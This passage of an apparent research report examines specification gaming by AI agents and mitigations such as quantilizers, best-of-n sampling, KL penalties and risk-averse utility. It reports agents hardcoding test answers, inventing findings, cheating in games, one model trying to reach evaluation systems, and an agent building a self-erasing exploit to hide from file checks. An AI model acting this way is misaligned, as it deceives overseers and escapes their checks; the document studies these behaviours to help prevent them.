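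One of the rare deliberate exploits illustrates the selection effect in the best-of-n calculation. A search program kept several versions of a C compiler and developed the one with the best score on the visible tests. An early version was a 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version contained no compiler. The agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The search program selected this version because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

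The typical gap never disappeared as the number of search steps increased, and the largest gaps often widened. This also fits the best-of-n calculation, although here the number of strategies grew through longer search rather than wider permissions.

### Harder tasks with the same freedom

Thaman's comparison of standard and hard tasks comes closer to isolating a single cause, because both versions had the same interface and exploits. The table gives exploit rates for some of the models.

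| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be conclusive on their own, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 13 models. The cause of the rise is less certain. The hard tasks had two to ten times as much data, but they also had decoys, tighter limits on time and memory, and extra hidden checks. The hidden checks could have discouraged honest work in the same way as the hidden standard at the fifth step of a chain.

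*Hack-Verifiable Environments* made its games harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and shuffling a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. The planted exploits remained available throughout. As difficulty increased over five levels, hack rates rose steadily for most of the five models and in most of the games.

The limit on guesses in Wordle is a constraint that leaves the agent fewer honest moves, and agents responded to it by cheating more. A tight cap on tool calls might have the same effect on the shop's complaints agent. If six calls are too few to investigate a claim properly, the agent may invent the findings.

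Impossible tasks are the extreme case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that nobody could solve it. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Permission to give up on a task can reduce specification gaming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models several data-entry tasks, one of which had an empty instruction file. When the prompt told models to skip any task they could not solve, Grok 4 still invented an answer in 7% of runs, while every other model did so in fewer than 3%. Similar permission worked less well in coding tasks.

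Cheating rates on hard tasks can also mislead when they are calculated from successful runs only. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's finding, from early 2026, that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. Suppose an agent cheats its way to success in 5% of runs on every task, and succeeds honestly in 80% of runs on easy tasks and 25% on hard ones. Cheating then accounts for 6% of its successes on easy tasks and 17% on hard ones, even though it cheats equally often on both.

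### Scores the agent can see

In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), Von Arx, Chan and Barnes compared how often o3 cheated on two sets of tasks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended research problems in machine learning, such as making a program run as fast as possible, while HCAST consists mainly of ordinary software tasks. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (30%) and 8 of 1,087 HCAST runs (0.7%).

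The rate of gaming was more than forty times as high in the research problems, but METR attributed the difference largely to visible scoring. In those problems, o3 could see the whole scoring function, so it could work out how to raise its score without doing the research. The difference is therefore weaker evidence that open-endedness increases gaming than its size suggests.

Other results support this explanation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, several of which left very little open. Averaged over the models, three settings produced the highest rates:

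- Easy coding problems. One of the tests expected a wrong answer, and the model could pass it only by writing code it had reason to think incorrect.
- Multiple choice with a revealed score. The prompt told the model that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer.
- Sales. The model had to record the quarter's confirmed sales, which were too few to meet its quota. It could reach the quota by logging invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale.

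A multiple-choice question is about as closed as a task can be, with no tools to choose, no steps to plan and a clear end point. The model can still game the specification, because one wrong answer scores higher than the right one. In all three settings, the model had information about what would count as success but could not fully achieve it honestly.

One limit of these results is that a model told which answer earns the most points may take that as an instruction to choose it. The coding results also don't show whether difficulty affects gaming, because a model counted as gaming only if its code passed every test. A model that could not solve a hard problem usually could not game it either, which may be why easy coding problems produced more gaming than hard ones, the reverse of Thaman's result.

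The eight settings also include no long coding projects or computer-use tasks, so they provide little evidence about the most open-ended work. They show that a model can game a task with little freedom, but not whether more freedom would make gaming more common.

In practice, visible scoring and open-endedness tend to occur together. An agent told to make a program as fast as possible has to measure speed to know whether it is making progress, and the task has no fixed answer that the experimenter could hide. The shop's cost-cutting agent likewise has to see what refunds cost. Open-ended tasks may therefore have high exploit rates even if open-endedness itself does not cause exploits.

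That would still make open-endedness a useful warning sign, but it would change the remedy. The shop could let the agent choose its own strategies while keeping the final measurement out of its reach, for example by having someone else check a sample of refused claims. Thaman found that similar safeguards, including restricted file access, removed most of the gaming without reducing the number of tasks the models completed.

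In Thaman's benchmark, the type of goal made only a modest difference. o3 had its highest exploit rate, 14.5%, when speeding up code, which is the most open-ended of the four kinds of work because it has no single correct result. Its rate was nearly as high, 13.2%, when tracing faults through logs, where the answers are definite, and lowest, 7.5%, on the data pipeline.

### Differences between models, and how quickly rates change

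Exploit rates depend at least as much on the model as on the task. On Thaman's standard tasks, rates ranged from zero to 13.9% across models, while moving to the hard tasks raised no model's rate by more than 8.4 percentage points.

Training explains part of the difference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but developers then trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning. V3 gamed 0.6% of Thaman's standard tasks, while R1-Zero gamed 13.9%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and found that the exploit rate rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms. It rose much more in coding settings than elsewhere, perhaps because much of the training used coding problems.

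More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at low and high reasoning effort gamed more at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. If the number of strategies an agent considers were the main cause of gaming, one might expect a larger and more consistent effect.

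A model that behaves well in one setting may not behave well in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested 12 models on series of three games, with four kinds of planted exploit. The table shows the share of series in which a model used each exploit.

| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the game's code | Reading the opponent's instructions | Altering what the opponent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
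| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

A single trust score would describe these models poorly. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the solution file but exploited a bug in more than a quarter of its series. If the shop uses an agent's record to decide how much freedom to allow it, that record needs to come from similar work. Some of these figures may be too high because the software counted any reading of the hidden solution as a hack, even if the agent was only looking around.

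In the same games, telling models to follow the rules lowered the hack rate in all five models tested, and explicitly forbidding hacks lowered it further, but never to zero. Threatening a model with replacement made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under pressure. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit being tested, gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less in coding. The researchers expect such instructions to work less well in real use, where nobody knows all the exploits in advance.

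AISI looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, where models have to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated systems. The goal is exact, but the model largely chooses how to reach it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested tried to cheat, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. It treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor probably missed some attempts.

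All these rates are from July 2026 or earlier and may be out of date. Christian Cawley's December 2026 article *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If cheating has become much rarer, the shop can worry less about any given task, but the comparisons between tasks could still hold. For instance, hard tasks might still double the rate, from 0.5% to 1%.

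A lower measured rate could also mean that models have become better at hiding what they do. METR raised this possibility in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, before the newer models appeared. It was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to evade monitoring.

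### Why collected incidents give no rates

Besides running experiments, researchers are documenting a growing number of individual cases. *AI Finds A Way* collects 26 accounts, and the US standards agency, NIST, has found agents looking up answers during evaluations instead of working them out. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their assignment, deceived someone, or did both. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, so that checks on the system's files would not reveal it.

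Such collections show what agents are capable of, which matters for judging the stakes, but they can't show how often specification gaming happens, because nobody has counted the runs without incidents. Suppose a collection contains 30 incidents involving open-ended agents and 10 involving fixed workflows. If the agents completed 3 million tasks and the workflows 10,000, the workflows went wrong a hundred times as often per task.

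Collected incidents are also unrepresentative. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) drew its incidents from published reports, private disclosures by AI companies and METR's own evaluations. Companies monitor some systems more closely than others, and an agent that deletes evidence of its actions is more likely to appear in a report than one that quietly skips a step. Open-ended agents may be over-represented because their misbehaviour is more interesting to report.

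METR concluded from its wider investigation that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to do so. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

### An experiment that varies open-endedness alone

None of the main comparisons changes the agent's freedom and keeps everything else the same.

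| Comparison | Main difference | What else changed | Agent's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman, longer chains | Number of steps | Whether the agent could check its work | Same within each step |
| Thaman, hard tasks | Amount of honest work | Hidden checks, decoys, time and memory limits | About the same |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, difficulty | Difficulty of the game | Fewer guesses in Wordle | Same or less |
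| Zhao and colleagues | Size of the program | Difficulty, and code covered by each test | More design decisions |
| Von Arx and colleagues | Research or software tasks | Visible scoring, subject and difficulty | More in the research tasks |

The two comparisons in which freedom increased also had the most other differences. Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, which allowed finer control of a car's acceleration, is closer to a direct test, but it used small neural networks that had no instructions to interpret.

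A direct test with language models would be feasible. An experimenter could build a simulated version of the shop in which one badly packed product causes most of the returns, and give agents the same task in three forms:

1. Set steps. List the returns, group them by product, read the complaints about the worst product and propose a change to its packing.
2. Set outcome. Find the main cause of returns and fix it.
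3. Open goal. Lower refund costs.

Every agent would have the same records, tools, exploits, limit on tool calls and running total of refund costs. The same model would attempt all three forms, so trust would not vary either. Only the instructions, and therefore the number of decisions left to the agent, would differ.

The main complication is that a list of steps makes the work easier, so if agents gamed the open goal more often, difficulty could again be the reason. The experimenter would therefore need several versions of each form, some with more products or messier records, and would first run them all with the exploits removed to measure how often agents succeed honestly and how many tool calls they need. The comparison would then use only versions that match on both measures, such as a set-steps version with very messy records and an open-goal version with tidy ones.

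This design would also test the two theories of gaming against each other. If agents cheat when an exploit is easier than honest work, matched versions should produce about the same exploit rate. If they cheat because they compare more strategies, the rate should be higher for the open goal.

The experimenter would also have to define gaming in a way that fits all three forms. Only an agent with set steps can cheat by skipping one, and bypassing or faking required steps was the most common type of exploit in Thaman's benchmark, at 31% of the total. Counting such cases would make the fixed procedure look worse even if the agent were no more inclined to cheat under it. A fairer measure would count only actions that are wrong under all three forms, such as hiding the refund form or falsifying the cost records.

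The experiment would need many more runs per condition than most of these studies used. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the exploit rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 435 runs of each form. Thaman paid between $5 and $50 per run, so comparing two forms on one model would cost between about $4,000 and $44,000. Testing newer models that rarely cheat would cost more, because detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes more than ten times as many runs.

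## Limiting how hard the agent pursues its goal

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal to a limited degree instead of seeking the highest possible score. The simplest kind sets a fixed target, such as a five per cent cut in refund costs, but leaves the method open. The agent could meet that target by hiding the refund form, which is probably the quickest way.

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits the agent's method as well. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring part of a range of ordinary actions. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes it in the summary *New paper* as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring action.

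### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer makes a decision in four steps:

1. Take a base distribution D, such as how often experienced shop managers would choose each action.
2. Rank the actions by the proxy, here the expected saving on refunds.
3. Go down the ranking from the top, collecting actions until their total probability under D reaches q.
4. Pick one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

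With q = 0.1, the agent picks at random from the top tenth of the managers' actions, as ranked by the proxy. With q = 1, it imitates the managers. As q approaches 0, it approaches maximizing the proxy, but only among actions a manager might take.

Each collected action becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under D, and every other action becomes impossible. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then

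Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

This cap limits harm even when nobody can say in advance which actions are harmful. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of action a. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the managers' ordinary decisions lose the shop an average of $20 each in goodwill, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses it at most $200 per decision on average, whatever loopholes the proxy contains.

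Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer while keeping expected cost within 1/q times the base distribution's for every possible cost function. One possible function puts all the cost on a single action, so the agent can satisfy the constraint only if that action is at most 1/q times as likely as under D. The same cap applies to every other action. The quantilizer maximizes the expected score under these caps by raising the top-ranked action to its cap, then the next, until it has no probability left to assign.

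A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* points out that the theorem matters most to someone who has a safe base distribution but doesn't know which actions are harmful. If the shop already knows that hiding the form is harmful, it can forbid that action and let the agent optimize harder among the rest.

### How mild the agent must be when exploits are common

Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 under the base distribution is a harmful exploit and that it ranks highest on the proxy. A maximizer always takes it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it 1% of the time, because it samples from the top tenth of the distribution and the exploit makes up 1% of that tenth. If a more open-ended task raises the exploit's share of the base distribution to 1 in 100, the same quantilizer takes it 10% of the time. Keeping the risk at 1% would then require q = 1, which means the agent only imitates the base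 distribution and the proxy has no influence.

In general, let p be the exploit's share of the base distribution and ε the risk the shop will tolerate. As long as p is no larger than q, the quantilizer takes the exploit with probability p/q, so the shop needs

q ≥ p/ε

If p is larger than ε, no setting works, since even an imitator would take the exploit too often.

Lowering the risk also means the shop loses some useful work. The table uses the earlier example, in which honest strategies have normally distributed values and errors, and an exploit scores 10 on the proxy but has a true value of −5.

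| q | Chance of exploit, p = 1/1,000 | Expected true value | Chance of exploit, p = 1/100 | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.005 | 1% | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.55 | 2% | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.18 | 10% | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.22 | 100% | −5 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −5 | 100% | −5 |

When the exploit's share is 1 in 1,000, the best setting is q ≈ 0.025, which gives an expected true value of 1.40. When the share is 1 in 100, the best setting is q ≈ 1/6, and the expected true value falls to 0.71. The shop should therefore constrain the agent more when exploits are more common, and expect less from it even at the best setting.

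This supports scaling constraints with open-endedness only if exploits make up a larger *share* of the strategies in freer tasks. A wider choice of strategies usually adds honest ones too. If both kinds become ten times as numerous and every strategy is equally likely, p stays the same and so does the right q. A larger action space therefore doesn't by itself make a quantilizer riskier, although it was a source of trouble in the best-of-n calculation.

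The measured exploit rates give a rough idea of realistic values for q. Suppose Thaman's models served as the base distribution and their exploits ranked highest. Their exploit rates averaged 4.6% on standard tasks and 9.2% on hard ones, so keeping the risk at 10% would require q of at least 0.46 and 0.92, respectively. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate on standard tasks was 13.9%, so even imitating it (q = 1) would exceed the limit.

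### Quantilizing one step at a time

An agent usually chooses its actions one by one, and quantilizing each choice separately gives much weaker protection. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Suppose the managers make a harsh choice 10% of the time at each of three independent steps: where to put the refund form, what documents to demand and how quickly to answer. Any one harsh choice is tolerable, but all three make refunds practically impossible. The managers make all three 1 time in 1,000. An agent that quantilizes complete plans with q = 0.1 makes all three at most 1 time in 100. If the agent instead quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, and the harsh choice always saves the most money, it makes all three every time.

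If an agent quantilizes each of T steps separately, a sequence of actions can become up to 1/q^T times as likely as under the base distribution. To keep this factor at 10, the agent would have to use q = 0.79 at each of 10 steps, or q = 0.98 at each of 100. At 100 steps, it could discard only the worst 2% of options each time, which is close to pure imitation.

Small risks also add up over T steps when a single exploit is enough to cause harm. Keeping the total risk below ε requires roughly q ≥ Tp/ε, so a longer task needs milder optimization even if it is no more open-ended.

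Choosing between complete plans avoids the compounding, but this is only practical when an agent can try several plans without consequences. A coding agent can write ten versions of a program and discard nine, but the shop's cost-cutting agent can't test plans this way because it can run the quarter only once.

### Carey's test and the conditions for quantilizing

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. The quantilizers learned to imitate the top-scoring fraction of recorded human attempts. Carey compared them with an imitator that learned from all the attempts and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy.

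| Task | Proxy | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers against the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Make a simulated robot hop forward | Forward lean | Leaned over and fell | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Play video pinball without a known trick | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely | Somewhat worse |

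The quantilizers beat the maximizer on all three tasks. Carey reports in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but it beat imitation only on the hopping robot task. The amount of data may be one reason. Carey had 3,835 recorded attempts at hopping, so the top 1% left 38 to learn from, while the top 1% of the 380 pinball games would leave only four.

Carey also worked out when quantilizing offers the best worst-case guarantee, assuming that the demonstrations do reasonably well on whatever the proxy omits.

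| Errors the proxy can make | Method with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Overrates actions by any amount, underrates them by a limited amount | Quantilizing |
| Underrates actions by any amount, overrates them by a limited amount | Maximizing or imitating |
| Overrates or underrates actions by any amount | Imitating |

If the proxy never underrates an action, and the demonstrators lose at most k on average through things the proxy omits, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. If the proxy can underrate an action by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, or 9c when q = 0.1, because unmeasured gains can offset unmeasured losses in the demonstrators' average. For example, managers who usually win goodwill but occasionally enrage a customer may look harmless on average, but a quantilizer could select the actions that enraged someone.

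An agent with access to the whole shop can help or harm staff, suppliers and customers in ways that refund costs don't measure. The more varied these side effects are, the closer the task comes to the case where only imitation has a guarantee. However, only pinball among Carey's tasks met the condition for quantilizing, and quantilizing did best on a different task, so the conditions predict average performance poorly.

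### The few-bits objection

Critics argue that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer with a very short output. They say a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 has the same power as a maximizer that can send only ten bits, because log₂(1,024) = 10. Anyone who thinks a superhuman maximizer would be dangerous even with a short output should therefore distrust a quantilizer.

The equivalence has to hold in both directions. A maximizer can match the quantilizer by searching a numbered list of random draws from the base distribution. About one draw in 1,024 belongs to the top 1/1,024, so the maximizer can usually identify a suitable one with a number of ten bits or slightly more. Conversely, if the base distribution halves a strategy's probability with each extra bit in its description, the best strategy that a maximizer can describe in ten bits has a probability of about 1/1,024. The quantilizer's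 selection is then at least as good by the proxy.

The second half of the argument fails if the base distribution is human behaviour, because shop managers don't seize data centres to minimize refunds, even though that plan has a short description. Only the first half then applies, which means the agent can use ten bits to choose among things a manager might have done. That is dangerous if about one in a thousand of those things is a harmful exploit, as the rule q ≥ p/ε implies.

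The base distribution also has to account for delegation, because an agent that only needs to reach a target might build a maximizer to reach it. MIRI argued that a quantilizer would avoid this if delegating to a maximizer was very unlikely under its base distribution. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2016, because people now routinely delegate work to AI agents. A realistic record of managers' behaviour would include telling an agent to get refund costs as low as possible.

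### Best-of-n sampling and penalties for departing from a reference model

Best-of-n sampling, already used with language models, closely resembles quantilization. A model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. An answer with probability p under the original model has at most a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of being returned, a bound that *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses in its proofs. This is never more than np, so best-of-ten can make an answer at most ten times as likely, the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

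Best-of-n uses the allowance less efficiently than a quantilizer, but it is more convenient. In the loophole example, best-of-ten has an expected true value of 1.03, compared with 1.18 for the quantilizer, at almost the same risk of an exploit. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling from a trusted model and keeping answers above a chosen percentile, and describes best-of-n as simpler and almost as good. But developers often increase n, and every increase weakens the cap. In Zhao and colleagues' coding experiments, the largest gaps between results on visible and hidden tests often widened as the search grew longer.

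Training usually relies on a different limit. Developers reward a model for a high score and subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, typically an earlier version of itself. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / reference probability) over the new model's own outputs. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the standard solution:

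new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(λ × score)

A larger λ means a weaker penalty. Unlike a quantilizer, this formula puts no fixed cap on how much more likely an action can become. In the example with one exploit per 1,000 strategies, λ = 0.25 gives the exploit a 1.1% chance when its score is 10, 12% when it is 20, and 63% when it is 30. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives it a 1% chance in all three cases, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. A KL penalty is therefore more vulnerable than a quantilizer to rare, very large errors in the proxy.

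The honest strategies it picks are also less valuable in this example. At λ = 0.25, their true value averages 0.25, compared with 1.24 for those the quantilizer picks at about the same risk.

### Why penalties weaken in novel situations

Developers rarely have the trusted behaviour itself to use as a reference, so they use a model that learned to imitate it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL penalty based on such a model can fail even if the people it imitates would never misbehave.

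The proof concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives more weight to shorter ones. Suppose it has learned from the shop's managers, and that no delivery company has ever gone bankrupt on them. Two explanations fit the records equally well:

- The managers treat customers decently.
- The managers treat customers decently until a delivery company goes bankrupt, and then cut refunds by any means available.

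The second explanation takes longer to state, so the imitator gives it less weight, but no record can rule it out. If it is ten bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the weight of the first. When a delivery company does go bankrupt, an agent can start to behave as the second explanation predicts. This switch adds about ten bits, or seven nats, to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, and afterwards the KL penalty barely restrains the agent.

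Adding more records of normal weeks does not solve the problem. As the records grow, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, which raises the penalty for switching. But Cohen and colleagues show that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. The agent played a teacher chatting with a student, and was rewarded when a sentiment classifier judged the student's replies positive. Mixtral, an open model, was both the student and the reference model. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and the classifier gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget to establish the silence in the first few turns, and needed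 almost none to maintain it.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference model would do only once in 22,000 conversations. The agent with this budget often sent empty messages. GPT-3.5 rated the reference model's teaching as better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, the 20-nat agent sent empty messages more often, and the 10-nat agent sent them about as often as before. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average penalty per word is low.

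These results come from only three trained agents at each budget. They show that an agent can amplify a simple behaviour its reference model rarely produces. They don't confirm the theory's prediction that high-reward strategies will generally be simple, because silence just happened to be both simple and well rewarded in this experiment.

This weakness affects open-ended tasks most. The refund workflow gets similar messages every day, so its reference model has many relevant examples. An agent that runs the shop for three months is far more likely to meet a situation that no manager in the records has faced. A quantilizer that uses a learned base distribution has the same problem. The managers' true probability of an exploit may be zero while the imitator assigns it 1 in 1,000, and p in the rule q ≥ p/ε has to be the imitator's figure.

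As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the managers' behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Where the explanations disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the true explanation is in the set, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the managers themselves. The chance of asking for help also shrinks towards zero over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model.

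A working version would limit the agent more tightly in unfamiliar situations and less tightly in routine ones, so the shop would not have to judge in advance how open-ended the task was. The shop's open-ended agent would still ask for help more often than its refund workflow, because it would encounter more unfamiliar situations.

### Limiting selection when the model answers

Recent work tries to get the benefit of many samples without the decline in answer quality that follows when a search exploits errors in the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n eventually suffers this decline, and propose an algorithm that accepts or rejects samples to stay near the original model's distribution. The algorithm penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more steeply than KL divergence does. Beyond a certain number of samples,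 drawing more makes no difference, so it does not cause the decline.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can achieve. In the worst case, the result falls short of the best policy by at least

¼ × √(C × E)

where E is the reward model's mean squared error on typical answers, and C measures how rarely the original model produces the best policy's answers. If there is a single best answer, C is one divided by its probability. An answer that is 100 times rarer therefore makes the worst-case shortfall ten times as large. C may be very large on open-ended tasks, where the best solution is often an unusual one, so mild optimization gives up more there.

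Khalaf and colleagues try to find the point at which selection should stop. Their method, HedgeTune, uses examples with both proxy scores and true scores to choose the number of samples, or the degree of randomness in choosing among them. It relies on a theorem that, as selection strengthens, the expected true score either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem doesn't hold as generally as they state it. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of best-of-n is 0.40 with one sample, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with fifty and 0.63 with a thousand. HedgeTune should still work in the common case of a single rise and fall. For an open-ended task, the requirement for true scores is harder to meet, since the shop may not learn the real value of a strategy for a year.

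In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider Huang and colleagues' method too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. When the network predicts an answer's features badly, the answer is probably unusual in a way that makes its score unreliable, and the software lowers the score accordingly.

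They tested this on answers from a small Llama model. On school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, unlike the problems the network had learned from, accuracy ended at 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with both. It was highest, at 22.1%, with the penalty alone, which selects the most typical answer.

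Typicality is a good guide when questions have definite answers that the model often gets right. On an open-ended task, penalizing atypical outputs would also penalize a good but unusual strategy such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

### Risk-averse agents

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes limiting how much an agent values additional resources. Its main concern is an AI that has acquired goals its developers didn't intend and might rebel to pursue them. If such an agent valued each extra dollar less than the one before, people could pay it to cooperate. The proposal recommends the utility function

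u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars. With α = 0.01, the agent prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. It even prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. The method stops working if an agent is more confident that a rebellion would succeed than that people would pay.

Unlike quantilizing, risk aversion needs no base distribution. In comments on Forethought's newsletter, one of the proposal's authors called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. But risk aversion does little about ordinary specification gaming. Hiding the refund form involves hardly any risk to the agent's own resources, so a risk-averse agent has no special reason to avoid it. Too much risk aversion can even encourage petty misconduct. Forethought gives the example of an agent that steals $10 with near certainty because it finds a 51% chance of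 $394 too risky.

This limit gets stronger as the stakes rise. With α = 0.000001, an agent is almost neutral about gambles of $1,000 but strongly averse to gambling for enormous wealth. The same utility function would let the cost-cutting agent try unusual packaging but discourage it from a risky attempt to seize resources, however open-ended its instructions.

Training has only partly instilled this disposition. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, researchers trained a small Qwen model on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. The model chose the cautious option labelled as cooperation 2.45% of the time before this training and between 46% and 67% of the time afterwards, depending on the training method. A failsafe against rebellion would need to be much more consistent. In a discussion of the proposal, *Risk Averse AIs*, one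 of its authors was unsure whether training could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse in situations very different from their training.

The form of the decision matters as well as the stakes. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, trained four models to act like that character, and compared them with models trained directly on menus of gambles. When asked to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, the menu-trained models often answered in their old format and put everything on the gamble. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases across four changed formats, compared with 46% to 57% for the menu-trained versions. On two Gemma models, menu training did as well or better.

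Character training made the larger Gemma model too cautious, so that it refused favourable gambles in every test close to the point of indifference. It also strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards. An agent that cares mainly about immediate rewards would be a poor choice for the shop, where neglecting customers brings immediate savings but later losses.

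## Limiting which actions the agent can take

An action limit, such as read-only access to the shop's website, removes some of the ways an agent can pursue its goal without changing how hard the agent pursues it. Unlike a quantilizer, an action limit does not require a record of what managers usually do. But somebody has to decide which actions to allow, and that becomes harder as the task becomes more open-ended.

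### Tools, arguments, reach and reversibility

The shop can limit the agent's action space in four places. An argument, in the second row, is a value the agent passes to a tool, such as a refund amount.

| What the shop sets | Example for the complaints agent | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools exist | Order lookup, email and refunds, but no website editor | Anything those three tools can do |
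| Which arguments a tool accepts | Refunds of up to $100, paid only to the original card | Many small refunds |
| Which files and accounts the tools reach | Only the orders of the customer who complained | Misuse of that customer's data |
| How long an effect stays reversible | Refunds wait a day before payment | Harm that nobody notices within a day |

Security engineers usually set these bounds by the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program no more access than its task needs. The refund workflow only needs to read one message and return one label, so least privilege removes almost all other access. The cost-cutting agent might need the order records, the website, the suppliers' contracts and the packing instructions, so it would keep most of its access.

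Least privilege therefore restricts the most open-ended agent the least, which is the opposite of what the thesis recommends. A shop can still follow both, because least privilege sets an upper limit on access and the shop may grant less.

### The PocketOS deletion

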